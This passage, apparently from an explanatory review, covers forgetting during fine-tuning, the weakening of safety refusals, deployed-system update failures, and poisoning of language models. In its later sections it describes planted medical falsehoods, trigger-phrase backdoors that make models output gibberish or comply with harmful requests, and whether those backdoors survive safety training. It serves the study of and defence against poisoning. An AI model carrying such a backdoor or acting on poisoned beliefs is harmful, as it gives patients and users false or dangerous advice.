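Here m is a running average of the weight's gradient, √v is the gradient's typical size, and ε is a small constant, normally 10⁻⁸. If a weight's gradient is always 10⁻⁷, then m and √v are both about 10⁻⁷, and the weight moves by about 0.91η at each step, almost as far as a weight with a gradient a thousand times larger. Raising ε to 10⁻⁴ cuts the step to 0.001η for the weight with the smaller gradient but only halves it for the other.

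Han and colleagues made this one change, for the final layer only, in models with 160 million to 12 billion weights that were learning Korean. They measured forgetting as the rise in loss on English text and computer code. The change removed 39.4% to 67.9% of the forgetting in seven of eight settings, with no clear harm to learning Korean. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the rise in loss fell from 0.629 to 0.202. In the eighth setting, the smallest model collapsed at the learning rate that otherwise worked best, although the change helped at lower rates. With one model, the change removed little of the forgetting in two of six runs, and the model learned less Korean in those runs.

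Developers can estimate the risk of forgetting before fine-tuning by measuring what share of the tokens in samples of old text rarely appear in the new data. Within each model that Han and colleagues tested, this share correctly ranked mathematics, code and Korean from least to most forgetting. The new data also affects where in the model forgetting occurs. When the researchers instead fine-tuned on English instructions, which use familiar words, forgetting moved to the MLPs, the layers that process each token's internal state between the attention steps. Freezing the MLPs removed 28% to 45% of the forgetting but also reduced learning by 4% to 15%, because the same weights were learning the new material. Attention may have a separate role, since freezing it in one model that learned from Korean instructions removed 43% of the forgetting with almost no loss of learning.

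### Learning rates

Raising ε shortens steps selectively, whereas a lower learning rate shortens all of them. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned four models of about one billion weights each at a range of learning rates. At the same loss on the new data, the versions trained at higher rates had forgotten more.

A model that takes large steps during fine-tuning drifts further from its original internal representations by the time it reaches a given loss than one that takes small steps. Doubling a step roughly doubles how far the representations turn from their original directions, but it less than doubles the improvement on the new data, because the loss is curved and flattens out as the step approaches the minimum.

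Springer and colleagues reported in 2025 that longer pretraining can make a model forget more, and the same account may explain why. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining. Rofin and colleagues found that this leaves models in sharper regions, where small changes to the weights alter the predictions more. In SmolLM3, a model with three billion weights, sharpness and later forgetting both jumped at the point in pretraining where the learning rate began to fall. The researchers acknowledge that this evidence is correlational.

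Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, vary the rate during fine-tuning. They prove that, under certain smoothness conditions, one step can raise the old loss by at most

C₁ η √L + C₂ η² L

where L is the current loss on the new data and C₁ and C₂ are constants. The two terms correspond to the slope and the curvature in the two-weight model. The square root appears because the gradient for a set of examples cannot exceed a constant times the square root of their loss. Prashant and colleagues therefore set the learning rate in proportion to 1/√L, so that the first term stays constant. A loss of 4 gives half the rate that a loss of 1 gives. In practice, they use a running average of the loss and cap the rate. The formula gives an upper limit on forgetting and not a prediction, so the case for the method rests on experiments.

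In one experiment, Qwen3-4B learned facts about 200 invented authors. The table shows its accuracy on those facts and how many percentage points its scores changed on MMLU (a broad test of knowledge) and on four older benchmarks taken together.

| Method | Accuracy on new facts | Change on MMLU | Average change on four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 53.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 83.5% | −19.6 | −9.6 |
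| Small fixed learning rate | 65.8% | −3.2 | −1.5 |
| LoRA | 82.3% | −9.2 | −7.4 |
| Loss-adaptive learning rate | 83.3% | −0.8 | +0.1 |

A small fixed rate prevented most of the forgetting but also much of the learning. This is compatible with the findings of Rofin and colleagues, who compared models by their loss on the training examples and did not measure how well they handled new ones. The adaptive rate avoided almost all of the trade-off here. It was less effective with Llama-3-8B, where the average drop was 1.2 points, compared with 9.0 for ordinary fine-tuning.

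LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small added set, gave only modest protection against forgetting. *Forgetting in Language Models* reports a test in which LoRA learned less and forgot more than ordinary fine-tuning. Han and colleagues found that, in their test, LoRA's protection came mostly from leaving the output embeddings frozen. When they trained those embeddings too, at LoRA's usual high learning rate, forgetting rose 23-fold.

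Forgetting can itself produce false answers. Ordinary fine-tuning on the invented authors lowered Qwen3-4B's score by 13.9 points on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions. With the same data, the adaptive rate reduced the drop to 2.6 points. Most of the new errors therefore came from the training method rather than from the data alone.

### Destroyed or out of reach

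A model that answers wrongly after fine-tuning may still hold the right answer in its weights. Harmon and colleagues found that a model specialised in programming might answer a question about a US president and then continue with computer code, which made the answer hard to extract. Showing the model a few examples of the expected format reduced the problem. The examples did not change the weights, so at least some of the knowledge had survived. The fall to 1.1% in mathematics might have a similar explanation, because either lost arithmetic or a changed way of answering could lower the score.

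Lost accuracy can also return during training. In *Collapse, Repair, and Drift*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) adapted three speech-recognition models to dialects of Chinese. Accuracy sometimes collapsed and then recovered as training continued, although the loss barely reflected either change. During a collapse, layers from different stages of training worked badly together when the researchers swapped them, which suggests that the layers had become temporarily mismatched but had not lost their knowledge. When the researchers bypassed the early collapse, the models still became substantially worse at Mandarin later in training, so the lasting decline did not depend on the collapse.

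Abro and Tahir tried to repair models after fine-tuning. Their method subtracts the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and breaks the result into patterns of change. It discards the patterns that are weak enough to be random noise and adds the rest back to the original weights. On average, this restored 81% of the points lost on benchmarks where scores had fallen and kept 97% of the accuracy on the new task. In the mathematics case, it recovered 87.6% of the loss, which would bring the score back to about 82%.

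This shows that the model could have learned medicine without losing most of its mathematics. Because the repair starts from a copy of the original weights, it is not evidence that the fine-tuned weights still contained the mathematics. Another repair method, taking a weighted average of the old and new weights, restored 76% of the lost points in Abro and Tahir's tests. But when Prashant and colleagues applied it to Qwen3-4B, the average loss on older benchmarks grew from 9.6 to 15.7 points.

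Han and colleagues had little success reversing the forgetting by editing the output embeddings. Removing the drift shared by the rare tokens reversed less than 5% of the forgetting, even early in training. Other changes to the same embeddings had partly compensated for the drift, and removing those instead increased forgetting by a factor of 1.6 to 2.4. Forgetting was therefore easier to prevent than to reverse, at least by editing one layer.

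### Loss of safety training

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but further fine-tuning can weaken this behaviour, as it can any other. Abro and Tahir tested refusals after fine-tuning two models on harmless data: Winogrande (puzzles about the meaning of sentences), WikiQA (questions about Wikipedia text) and MedQA (medical exam questions). The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model refused.

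| Model and new data | Original | Fine-tuned | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, Winogrande | 96.0% | 81.0% | 94.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, WikiQA | 97.0% | 100.0% | 97.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, MedQA | 95.0% | 99.5% | 91.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Winogrande | 88.0% | 75.5% | 84.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, WikiQA | 87.5% | 84.5% | 87.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MedQA | 87.5% | 79.0% | 84.0% |

Refusals fell in four cases out of six. The unchanged Qwen model scored between 95% and 97% in different rows, so differences of a point or two mean little, but the two falls on Winogrande were far larger. The harmfulness of the Llama model's answers, scored separately from 0 to 1, rose from 0.048 to 0.140 after fine-tuning on Winogrande. The fine-tuning loss contained no term for refusing harmful requests, so the model could lose that behavior even though nothing in the puzzles taught it to help with them.

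Fine-tuning can make a model refuse more harmless requests as well as more harmful ones. After training on WikiQA, Qwen refused every harmful request, but it also refused 15.6% of harmless ones, up from 2.8%. The repair brought that figure down to 4.0%. It also restored most of the lost refusals in the other models, although Abro and Tahir had not designed it for safety. On MedQA, however, the repaired Qwen refused fewer harmful requests than either the original or the fine-tuned version.

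## A machine-fault detector that learns in stages

A network that monitors a machine can lose all its older abilities if engineers teach it one type of fault after another, whereas fine-tuned language models usually keep most of theirs. In *ASBR-CL*, Li and Zhu (2026) trained a detector on four stages of bearing wear in turn. After the last stage, it assigned every measurement to that stage. Replaying 100 stored examples prevented most of the loss. However, a small replay memory gives each wrong label in it more influence, because the detector trains on the same few examples repeatedly.

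### Vibration data and rare faults

A bearing supports a rotating shaft, and damage to it changes how the machine vibrates. *KG-SR-LLM* defines bearing fault diagnosis as using vibration data to decide whether there is a fault and, if so, its type, position and severity. Li and Zhu cut vibration recordings into short windows and summarise each window as a list of numbers, including the mean, the highest peak and the root mean square (RMS), which measures the strength of the vibration. The network takes this list and outputs a label.

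New labels tend to arrive one after another. *Class Incremental Fault Diagnosis under Limited Fault Data* (2025) notes that new types of fault keep appearing as an industrial process runs. Wear also produces faults in order, since a bearing is slightly damaged before it is severely damaged. Examples of faults are scarce because machines run without faults most of the time. According to *A Safe-Domain Generative Adversarial Network with Swin Transformer*, a model trained on data with this imbalance favours the common classes, because they contribute most of the errors that training tries to reduce.

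Li and Zhu used two public data sets. The first came from a gearbox test rig and was split into windows of about one second, each represented by 92 numbers. The detector first learned to tell a healthy gearbox from one with a chipped tooth. It then learned three more faults in turn: a missing tooth, damage at the root of a tooth and damage to the surface. Each of the five conditions had 612 training windows.

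The second data set followed 15 bearings until they failed, with a recording of 1.28 seconds every minute. Each recording gave eight windows of 23 numbers. Nobody had inspected the bearings to label their wear, so Li and Zhu computed a health index from the vibration strength:

index = (current RMS − healthy RMS) / (RMS at failure − healthy RMS)

The index was limited to values between 0 and 1. A bearing was labelled Normal below 0.2, Slight from 0.2, Moderate from 0.5 and Severe from 0.8. The detector learned the stages in that order. Of the 44,240 training windows, 37,608 were Normal and only 816 were Severe.

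### What each new stage erased

In the simplest test, Li and Zhu fine-tuned the detector on each stage of wear without replaying earlier windows. They report an average accuracy of 28.92% over the four stages and 1.85% at the end. These figures match a detector that gives every window the label it learned last. Such a detector would have the following scores on their test data. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of windows it labels correctly in each stage learned so far.

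| After training on | Overall accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 100% | 100% |
| Slight | 8.4% | 50% |
| Moderate | 5.5% | 33.3% |
| Severe | 1.85% | 25% |

This is a harsh test of forgetting. Each training stage contained only one label, so the network could reduce its loss by giving that label to every input. Li and Zhu also used the Adam optimizer with a learning rate of 0.1, a hundred times the usual default, which may have made the overwriting worse.

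### A memory of 100 examples

Li and Zhu's method, ASBR-CL, is short for adaptive stage-aware balanced replay for continual learning. For the bearings, it works in three steps:

1. It divides 100 places in the memory about equally among the stages learned so far, which leaves 25 for each of the four stages at the end. It sorts the windows of a stage by time, cuts them into as many segments as there are places, and stores the window closest to the average of each segment.
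2. It draws 30% of the training examples from this memory. When the detector learns the Slight stage from 3,448 new windows, simply adding the 100 stored ones would give them a share of only 2.8%.
3. It saves versions of the detector during training and keeps the one with the best balanced accuracy on up to 100 other labelled windows.

The gearbox version draws half of its examples from the memory and omits the third step. Li and Zhu compared ASBR-CL with fine-tuning, ordinary replay, Learning without Forgetting (LwF) and iCaRL on the same network. LwF trains the network to keep giving its old answers to the new data, and iCaRL combines that idea with stored examples. The table gives the results after the last stage. Forgetting is the average fall, in percentage points, from the best earlier accuracy on each old task.

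| Method | Gearbox: accuracy | Gearbox: forgetting | Bearings: overall accuracy | Bearings: balanced accuracy | Bearings: forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 20.0% | 100.0 | 1.9% | 25.0% | 100.0 |
| LwF | 20.0% | 94.9 | 1.9% | 25.0% | 100.0 |
| iCaRL | 78.8% | 20.6 | 83.4% | 66.6% | 40.4 |
| Ordinary replay | 84.5% | 18.2 | 89.5% | 63.9% | 41.1 |
| ASBR-CL | 90.4% | 11.5 | 89.1% | 75.0% | 20.4 |

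The gearbox conditions are equally common in the test data, so overall and balanced accuracy are the same. For the bearings, the two measures rank the methods differently. Ordinary replay has the highest overall accuracy there, although it forgot twice as much as ASBR-CL.

ASBR-CL also scored better on average over all four stages. Assuming every method scored 100% on the first stage, when Normal was the only label, overall accuracy after the second and third stages averaged about 80% for ordinary replay and about 94% for ASBR-CL.

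### How overall accuracy hides a missed fault

The following counts are invented. Two detectors each label 1,000 windows, of which only ten come from a bearing close to failure.

| Stage | Windows | Correct, detector 1 | Correct, detector 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 900 | 890 | 850 |
| Slight | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| Moderate | 30 | 20 | 24 |
| Severe | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Overall accuracy | | 96.0% | 93.3% |
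| Balanced accuracy | | 62.2% | 86.9% |

Detector 1 has the better overall accuracy but misses every severe case. Detector 2 finds nine out of ten severe cases but raises 50 false alarms on healthy windows instead of 10. Balanced accuracy does not show whether the extra detections are worth the extra false alarms. It also penalizes labelling a Severe case as Moderate just as heavily as labelling it Normal, although the first mistake would still send someone to look at the bearing.

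Li and Zhu's bearing data are almost as lopsided. A program that always answered "Normal" would reach 85.0% overall accuracy on their test windows, higher than iCaRL's, but its balanced accuracy would be only 25%. The two scores for ASBR-CL imply that it misclassified about 30% of windows from the three worn stages, averaged across the stages, compared with 44% to 48% for ordinary replay.

The advantage of ASBR-CL is plausible but not firmly established. Each result comes from five training runs, and its lead over ordinary replay in balanced accuracy was not statistically significant after Li and Zhu corrected for multiple comparisons. Drawing more examples from memory does not by itself explain the lead, because adding that step to ordinary replay left balanced accuracy at 63.5%. The scores also depend on where the stages begin and end. With three stages instead of four, ASBR-CL's balanced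 accuracy was 90.0%, and with five it was 68.2%. Different minutes from the same bearing could appear in both the training and the test data, so the results do not show how well the detector would work on a bearing that was not in its training data.

### Wrong labels and faulty readings

Wrong fault labels often come from rules of thumb. Rombach, Michau and Fink (2020), in *Improving Generalization of Deep Fault Detection Models*, describe a rule that counts a machine as healthy for a set period after maintenance, which mislabels any machine the maintenance did not fix. People also misjudge faults. *Technical Language Supervision for Intelligent Fault Diagnosis in Process Industry* (2021) gives the example of an analyst who mistakes a minor fault for a severe one and orders a replacement part.

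Li and Zhu's health index could turn a brief sensor error into a lasting label error. The index averages vibration strength over five recordings, and it can never fall during a bearing's life. Suppose a bearing's vibration strength is 1 when healthy and 11 at failure, and a loose sensor produces a single reading of 31. The average rises to 7 and the index to 0.6. Every later recording then counts as at least Moderate, even if the bearing is still healthy.

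A sensor can also deteriorate slowly. *Research on Deep Learning-Based Method for Bearing Fault Diagnosis in TENG* deals with triboelectric nanogenerators, which turn friction into an electrical signal. As they wear, the signal degrades and the detector becomes less accurate. Retraining the detector on degraded signals can make it forget how faults looked when the device was new, so the method uses replay.

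Rombach and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels using simulated faults in a building's ventilation system. A detector trained on blended pairs of examples and their labels was 93% accurate on correctly labelled test data when 10% of the training labels were wrong, and 78% accurate when 40% were. The researchers also tested a version that used knowledge of which labels were wrong to blend those examples more heavily with correctly labelled ones, and its accuracy stayed at 93% to 94%. Engineers rarely know which labels are wrong, and they may not even notice that any are, because a detector that has learned a faulty rule will score well on test data labelled by the same rule. The third step of ASBR-CL has this weakness, since it would favour whichever version best matched the errors in its checking data.

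Those tests used all the training data at once, but a replay memory can give a wrong label more weight. When Li and Zhu's detector learns the Slight stage, it draws each of the 100 stored windows about 15 times as often as each new one. By the end, one mislabeled window among the 25 stored for Severe makes up 4% of the stored data for that stage, compared with 0.1% of the original 816 windows.

*Continual Learning on Noisy Data Streams via Self-Purified Replay* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2021) measures how wrong labels affect networks that learn from a stream of data with a small memory. The networks learned handwritten digits in five tasks and could store up to 300 examples. The table shows their accuracy after the last task.

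| Share of wrong labels | 20% | 40% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks learned together | 94.5% | 90.5% | 79.8% |
| Ordinary replay | 58.6% | 41.8% | 27.2% |
| Replay with a filtered memory | 85.4% | 86.7% | 84.8% |

Learning in sequence accounts for part of the gap between the first two rows. But as the share of wrong labels rises from 20% to 60%, ordinary replay loses 31 points while joint training loses 15. The method in the last row learns the features of the images without using their labels, then gives priority to examples near the centre of each class when filling the memory. At 20% wrong labels, this selection removed 96% of the wrong labels. It relies on the correct examples of a class forming the largest group, so it could fail if a maintenance rule mislabelled most examples of a rare fault in the same way.

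Wrong labels can also make networks lose correct knowledge. Cao, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *ErrorEraser*, put wrong labels into the first of several image tasks and left the later tasks correctly labelled. These networks forgot the first task faster, and learned the later tasks less well, than networks that had learned the first task from correct labels.

These findings complicate the common practice of replaying stored examples whose loss is rising. A rising loss normally means that the network is forgetting the example, but *Reliable Replay through Spatial Coherence in Online Continual Learning* (2026) points out that this signal is ambiguous when some labels are wrong, because replaying a wrong answer can lower accuracy. *May the Forgetting Be with You* (2024) uses the same signal to find errors. Its method suspends replay during some passes through the data and lets the network forget.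 The loss tends to rise faster on wrongly labelled examples than on correct ones, so the method can remove suspected errors from the memory.

All four replay studies used images, and Li and Zhu did not test wrong labels, so the size of the effect in a machine-fault detector is unknown. ASBR-CL chooses typical windows, which should keep out some isolated errors. It would protect little against a faulty rule that mislabelled a whole period, because the typical windows from that period would be mislabelled too.

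### Updates that broke deployed systems

The engineering evidence on forgetting and wrong labels therefore comes from benchmarks, not incidents. Updates have caused documented failures in deployed systems, but the public accounts of two prominent cases do not attribute the failures to overwritten weights or wrong training data.

The first case concerns Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, the company states that some of its cars stopped for school buses and then drove on while the buses still had their red lights flashing or stop arms out. The cars already had a feature meant to stop them from blocking buses. The fault appeared only after an August 2025 software release changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior, which caused the software in some cars to treat them as being in the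 way. Waymo knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions, and it finished installing a correction on 17 November.

This resembles forgetting, but the filing does not say whether Waymo had retrained a network or only changed other software.

It is also unclear how well the correction worked. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Texas stopped for a school bus and asked a remote worker whether the bus had active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No" and the car drove on, according to *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (Land Line, 2026). That error came from a person during use, not from training. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles, according to *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026). The blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software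 Fix* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes the regulator as finding that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after the correction. The correction may still have helped, because the fault had been in wide use for only about two months before it, and the later incidents may have accumulated over a much longer period.

In the second case, a machine-learning system received bad input. Cloudflare (2025), a company that carries traffic for many websites, uses a model to estimate whether each request comes from a person or a program. Every few minutes, its computers receive a new file listing the features the model should use. On 18 November 2025, a change in database permissions filled this file with duplicates, increasing it from about 60 features to more than the limit of 200, and software across the network crashed. An older version of the software kept running but gave every request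 a score of zero, so websites that used the score to block programs could also have blocked people.

The model's weights had not changed, and engineers ended the main outage after about three hours by restoring an earlier file. Cloudflare has since made its products fall back, where possible, on the last configuration known to work.

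## A medical language model trained on text with planted falsehoods

A language model can learn false medical claims from a tiny part of its training text and still pass the usual medical tests. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced some of a model's training text with false medical articles. Replacing 0.001% of the text made harmful answers more common. The experiment simulated data poisoning, the deliberate planting of false or harmful examples in training data. The fault detector learned one lesson after another, but these models were trained on true and false text mixed together, so their main failure was learning false claims rather than forgetting what they already knew.

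### The Pile and the models

The researchers used the Pile, a popular public collection of 22 sets of text. They classed seven as vulnerable to planted falsehoods because nobody checks them rigorously. These include web pages from Common Crawl, discussion sites and video subtitles. They classed the other fifteen as stable, including medical papers from PubMed and Wikipedia articles, although they warn that vandalism of less popular Wikipedia articles may escape notice. Most of the Pile's medical text comes from PubMed, but a significant part comes from Common Crawl.

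According to the technology site TechSpot, the researchers chose 20 topics each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. The 60 topics appear in about 4.5% of the Pile's documents. The false articles covered some of these topics, and the rest served as controls.

Alber and colleagues first trained seven models with 1.3 billion weights on 31.4 billion tokens each. One was trained only on the original text. For each of the other six, false articles about one field made up 0.5% or 1% of the tokens. These percentages are shares of all the training text, though TechSpot describes them as shares of the text on the chosen topics. Because the false articles covered only a few topics, they made up a much larger share of the training text on those topics. The researchers also trained models with four billion weights on 104.7 billion tokens, and tested smaller shares of false text about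 vaccines.

The researchers trained only their own models, which were far smaller than popular models such as GPT-4 and LLaMA 2. NYU Langone, the hospital system where the study's senior researcher works, wrongly writes that the team targeted those popular models. The researchers also fed the false articles directly into training, so the experiment measures what a model learns from false text that reaches it. It does not measure how easily someone could get such text into a company's training data, or how much of it the company's filters would remove.

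### Harmful answers

The models had not been trained to chat, so they could only continue a piece of text. The researchers gave them short openings, such as the name of a disease followed by "treatment" or "risks". The researchers then read hundreds of the continuations from clean and poisoned models and judged whether each could harm a patient.

The models trained on data with 0.5% or 1% false text produced more harmful passages about the targeted topics and, according to TechSpot, about other medical subjects. For vaccines, more than 10% of answers contained wrong information when 0.01% of the training data was false, according to Kowatek's *It's remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*, a repost of an Ars Technica report. At 0.001%, more than 7% of answers were harmful.

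*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model gave 4.8% more harmful answers than the clean model when planted falsehoods made up 0.001% of its training text. This probably means percentage points, because reviewers who read hundreds of passages could not have detected a relative increase that small. If so, the clean model gave harmful answers about 2% to 3% of the time, and the false articles roughly tripled that rate.

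### Why the benchmark scores stayed the same

The poisoned models scored about as well as the clean ones on five medical benchmarks. The design of these tests suggests several reasons.

The benchmarks cover far more topics than the false articles did. MedMCQA has 4,183 test questions from medical entrance exams, and the full collection spans more than 2,000 topics. If the questions were spread evenly over 2,000 topics, and false articles on ten of them made the model answer every question on those ten wrong, it would miss about 21 questions and its score would fall by at most 0.5 percentage points. Chance can easily move a score on a test of this size by 0.7 points. On the professional medicine part of MMLU, which has only 265 questions, chance can move the score by about 3 points.

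The test format also hides errors. In a multiple-choice test, the researchers count the option with the highest probability as the model's answer, so a falsehood the model has learned lowers its score only if it favours one of the wrong options. PubMedQA supplies a research abstract with each question, and the model can answer from the abstract even if it has learned something false about the subject. Models this small may also have scored close to chance on the harder exams, which would leave them few correct answers to lose.

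A model can therefore score well on these benchmarks and still be wrong about a particular treatment. For a similar reason, the bearing detector's overall accuracy hid the faults it missed. Questions about vaccine safety would have revealed the vaccine models' errors, but a tester would have needed to know to ask about vaccines.

### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

Alber and colleagues propose checking a model's answers against a knowledge graph, which is a database of facts in the form of two concepts and the relation between them. They used BIOS, a graph that a program had compiled from PubMed papers and abstracts. Their version holds 21,706 concepts and 416,302 facts. The check works as follows:

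1. GPT-4 extracts the medical claims from an answer and writes each one in the same three-part form, such as "aspirin, may treat, stroke".
2. A smaller language model finds the closest concepts and relation in the graph, so that "lung cancer" can match "lung carcinoma".
3. A program looks for the resulting fact in the graph. If it is missing, the program treats the claim as false.
4. If the original claim contained a negation, the program reverses the verdict. It accepts "aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke" because the graph has no entry saying that aspirin may treat it.

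The check caught 91.9% of harmful passages. Of the passages it flagged, 80.3% were harmful, so about one alarm in five was false.

In ordinary use, far more of the alarms would be false. The check judged 78.1% of the test passages correctly. The three percentages imply that about 71% of the test passages were harmful and that the check flagged about 56% of the harmless ones. Suppose the check screens 1,000 answers from a model that gives harmful answers 7% of the time.

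| | Harmful answers | Harmless answers |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 70 | 930 |
| Flagged | 64 | 525 |
| Passed | 6 | 405 |

The check would flag more than half of the model's answers, and only about one flag in nine would be correct. The flags could still be useful if they only prompted a closer look, but a hospital could not simply block every flagged answer.

Most of the errors seem to come from applying the check to ordinary prose. When the researchers skipped the first step and supplied claims taken directly from the graph, along with scrambled versions, the check caught 98.8% of the false claims and flagged no true ones. That test was also easier because every true claim was certain to be in the graph, whereas in practice a true claim can fail because the graph is incomplete. UMLS, a medical vocabulary the researchers also tried, was a poor reference because it contained only about 11%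 of the true relationships.

The graph can also be wrong because it comes from published papers, and as TechSpot points out, PubMed still contains treatments that have since been replaced on better evidence. The check screens only the model's answers, so the model keeps every false claim it has learned.

### Share or number of documents

The same number of false articles makes up a smaller share of a larger training set. This offers some protection if how much a model learns from false text depends on that share, but none if it depends on the number of false articles.

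Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents matters. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random in each model's training text. These documents trained the model to produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared.

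The attack worked on models of every size tested with 250 poisoned documents, but failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's, yet the effect was about the same. Two other attacks also depended on the number of poisoned examples. One made a model switch from English to German after a trigger. The other, carried out during fine-tuning, used a trigger to make a model comply with harmful requests, and it worked about equally well with 1,000 or 100,000 clean examples in the data.

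These experiments tested narrow behaviours that appear only after a trigger, not false medical beliefs, and the difference may be important. Ordinary text rarely contains the trigger phrase, so further training on it does little to contradict what the model has learned about the phrase. But ordinary text does include true statements about vaccines, which can contradict a false claim about one.

A simple case shows why this could matter. Suppose that a model with a squared-error loss sees the same input many times, sometimes with the right label and sometimes with a wrong one. The answer with the lowest total loss is the average of the labels. If n_wrong and n_right are the numbers of each, then

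distance moved towards the wrong answer = n_wrong / (n_wrong + n_right)

With 1,000 wrong labels and 9,000 right ones, the answer moves 10% of the way to the wrong label, but with 90,000 right ones it moves only 1.1%. If there are no right labels, as with a trigger phrase, it moves all the way, however much other text is in the training data. A language model is much more complicated, but the example suggests that for false beliefs, the share of false text on the same subject may matter more than the number of false documents or their share of the whole collection. Larger training sets would then give some protection for common subjects, and less for rare ones. Names of specific medications were among the rarest terms that Alber and colleagues counted in the Pile.

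The experiment does not settle whether the share of false text or the number of false articles matters. At 0.001%, the four-billion-weight model's training data included about a million tokens of false text, or roughly 1,750 articles of average length. The researchers estimate that a similar attack on the largest LLaMA 2 model, which was trained on two trillion tokens, would require 40,000 articles. That estimate assumes that the share must stay the same. If the number of articles matters instead, as it did for the triggers, the estimate is too high and large models are more vulnerable than it suggests.

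### Whether errors survive later training

The fine-tuning that developers usually do before releasing a model could overwrite errors from pretraining.

Alber and colleagues tried three ways of correcting their models. They fine-tuned one on 16,407 medical questions and answers. They instructed another to follow the best evidence and avoid harmful advice, and separately gave it the most relevant of 23 million PubMed abstracts to read before it answered. None of these methods significantly reduced the share of harmful answers. The instructions and abstracts were unlikely to help, because the model had never learned to follow instructions or make good use of supplied documents. The test with abstracts used only 30 prompts, so it could have missed a real improvement.

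Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) ran a more realistic test in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They trained models with 604 million to seven billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then turned the models into chatbots by training them first on example answers and then with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely.

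Some of the poisoned text gave wrong answers to 50 factual comparisons, such as whether Texas is larger than California. For each comparison, the researchers trained on 40 versions of the question and kept ten for testing. They measured whether the finished chatbot gave a higher probability to the false answer or the true one. The poisoned chatbots favoured the false answers more often than clean ones did. When the researchers asked the largest poisoned chatbot about Texas, it answered that the state is slightly smaller than California and gave made-up areas for both states that fit this claim. No trigger was necessary, so anyone who asked such a question could get a false answer.

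Safety training did overwrite one thing, a trigger meant to make the chatbots comply with harmful requests. Afterward, that trigger had no measurable effect on safety, although a trigger for gibberish survived even when only 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned. The difference fits the way gradient descent works. Safety training contains many harmful requests with refusals as the right answer, so it directly counteracts the first trigger, but it contains little or nothing about the size of Texas. Similarly, training the two-weight model on an unrelated input leaves a wrong answer unchanged. However, Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn to answer harmful requests coherently, which would have left less for safety training to remove.

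The experiment shows that false beliefs survived chat training, but not how much, if at all, that training weakened them. The researchers compared the finished chatbots with ones trained without the planted falsehoods, and did not measure the beliefs before chat training began. The models were also trained on only about 5% of the text that developers would normally use for the same design.

Other studies of triggers disagree about how well later training removes them. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean DPO switched off a trigger in models of three sizes, though the researchers had planted it during fine-tuning, not pretraining. Hubinger and colleagues also added triggers after pretraining, and reported in 2024 that safety training failed to remove them. Souly and colleagues found that further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened their language-switching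 trigger. They did not test whether any of their triggers would survive realistic safety training, and they describe earlier evidence on this as inconclusive.

### Poisoned fine-tuning on three medical tasks

Someone who controls the fine-tuning data can change a model's medical advice much more than Alber and colleagues did. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, fine-tuned several models on summaries of 1,000 real hospital records and tested them on about 200 others. The tasks were to advise on COVID-19 vaccination, prescribe drugs and recommend diagnostic tests. For each task, the researchers prepared a set of ordinary answers and a set of harmful ones.

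The table shows how often the models recommended a vaccine, a dangerous drug combination and an ultrasound scan after training on each set. PMC-LLaMA is a model specialised in medicine.

| Model | Training answers | Vaccine | Dangerous drugs | Ultrasound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Ordinary | 99.5% | 0.5% | 49.5% |
| GPT-4o | Harmful | 20.4% | 60.2% | 97.0% |
| GPT-4 | Ordinary | 99.5% | 1.0% | 19.9% |
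| GPT-4 | Harmful | 2.5% | 77.1% | 77.1% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | Ordinary | 100% | 5.5% | 36.3% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | Harmful | 12.9% | 94.5% | 100% |
| PMC-LLaMA 13B | Ordinary | 88.6% | 1.5% | 23.9% |
| PMC-LLaMA 13B | Harmful | 2.5% | 74.1% | 84.6% |

Training could also move a model just as far toward recommending the vaccine. Before fine-tuning, Llama-2 70B recommended it for 8.0% of patients. Fine-tuning on the ordinary answers raised this to 86.6%, while fine-tuning on the harmful ones instead lowered it to 2.5%.

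Yang and colleagues also varied the share of harmful answers, and the models gave more bad advice as it rose. For CT scans and X-rays, the effect levelled off when about 75% of the answers were harmful. The researchers conclude that complex medical tasks need a higher concentration of poisoned examples than simpler attacks do. Competition between harmful and harmless answers could explain this, because no trigger indicated when to use the harmful ones. However, the total number of examples appears to have stayed fixed, so the number of harmful answers rose with their share, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two.

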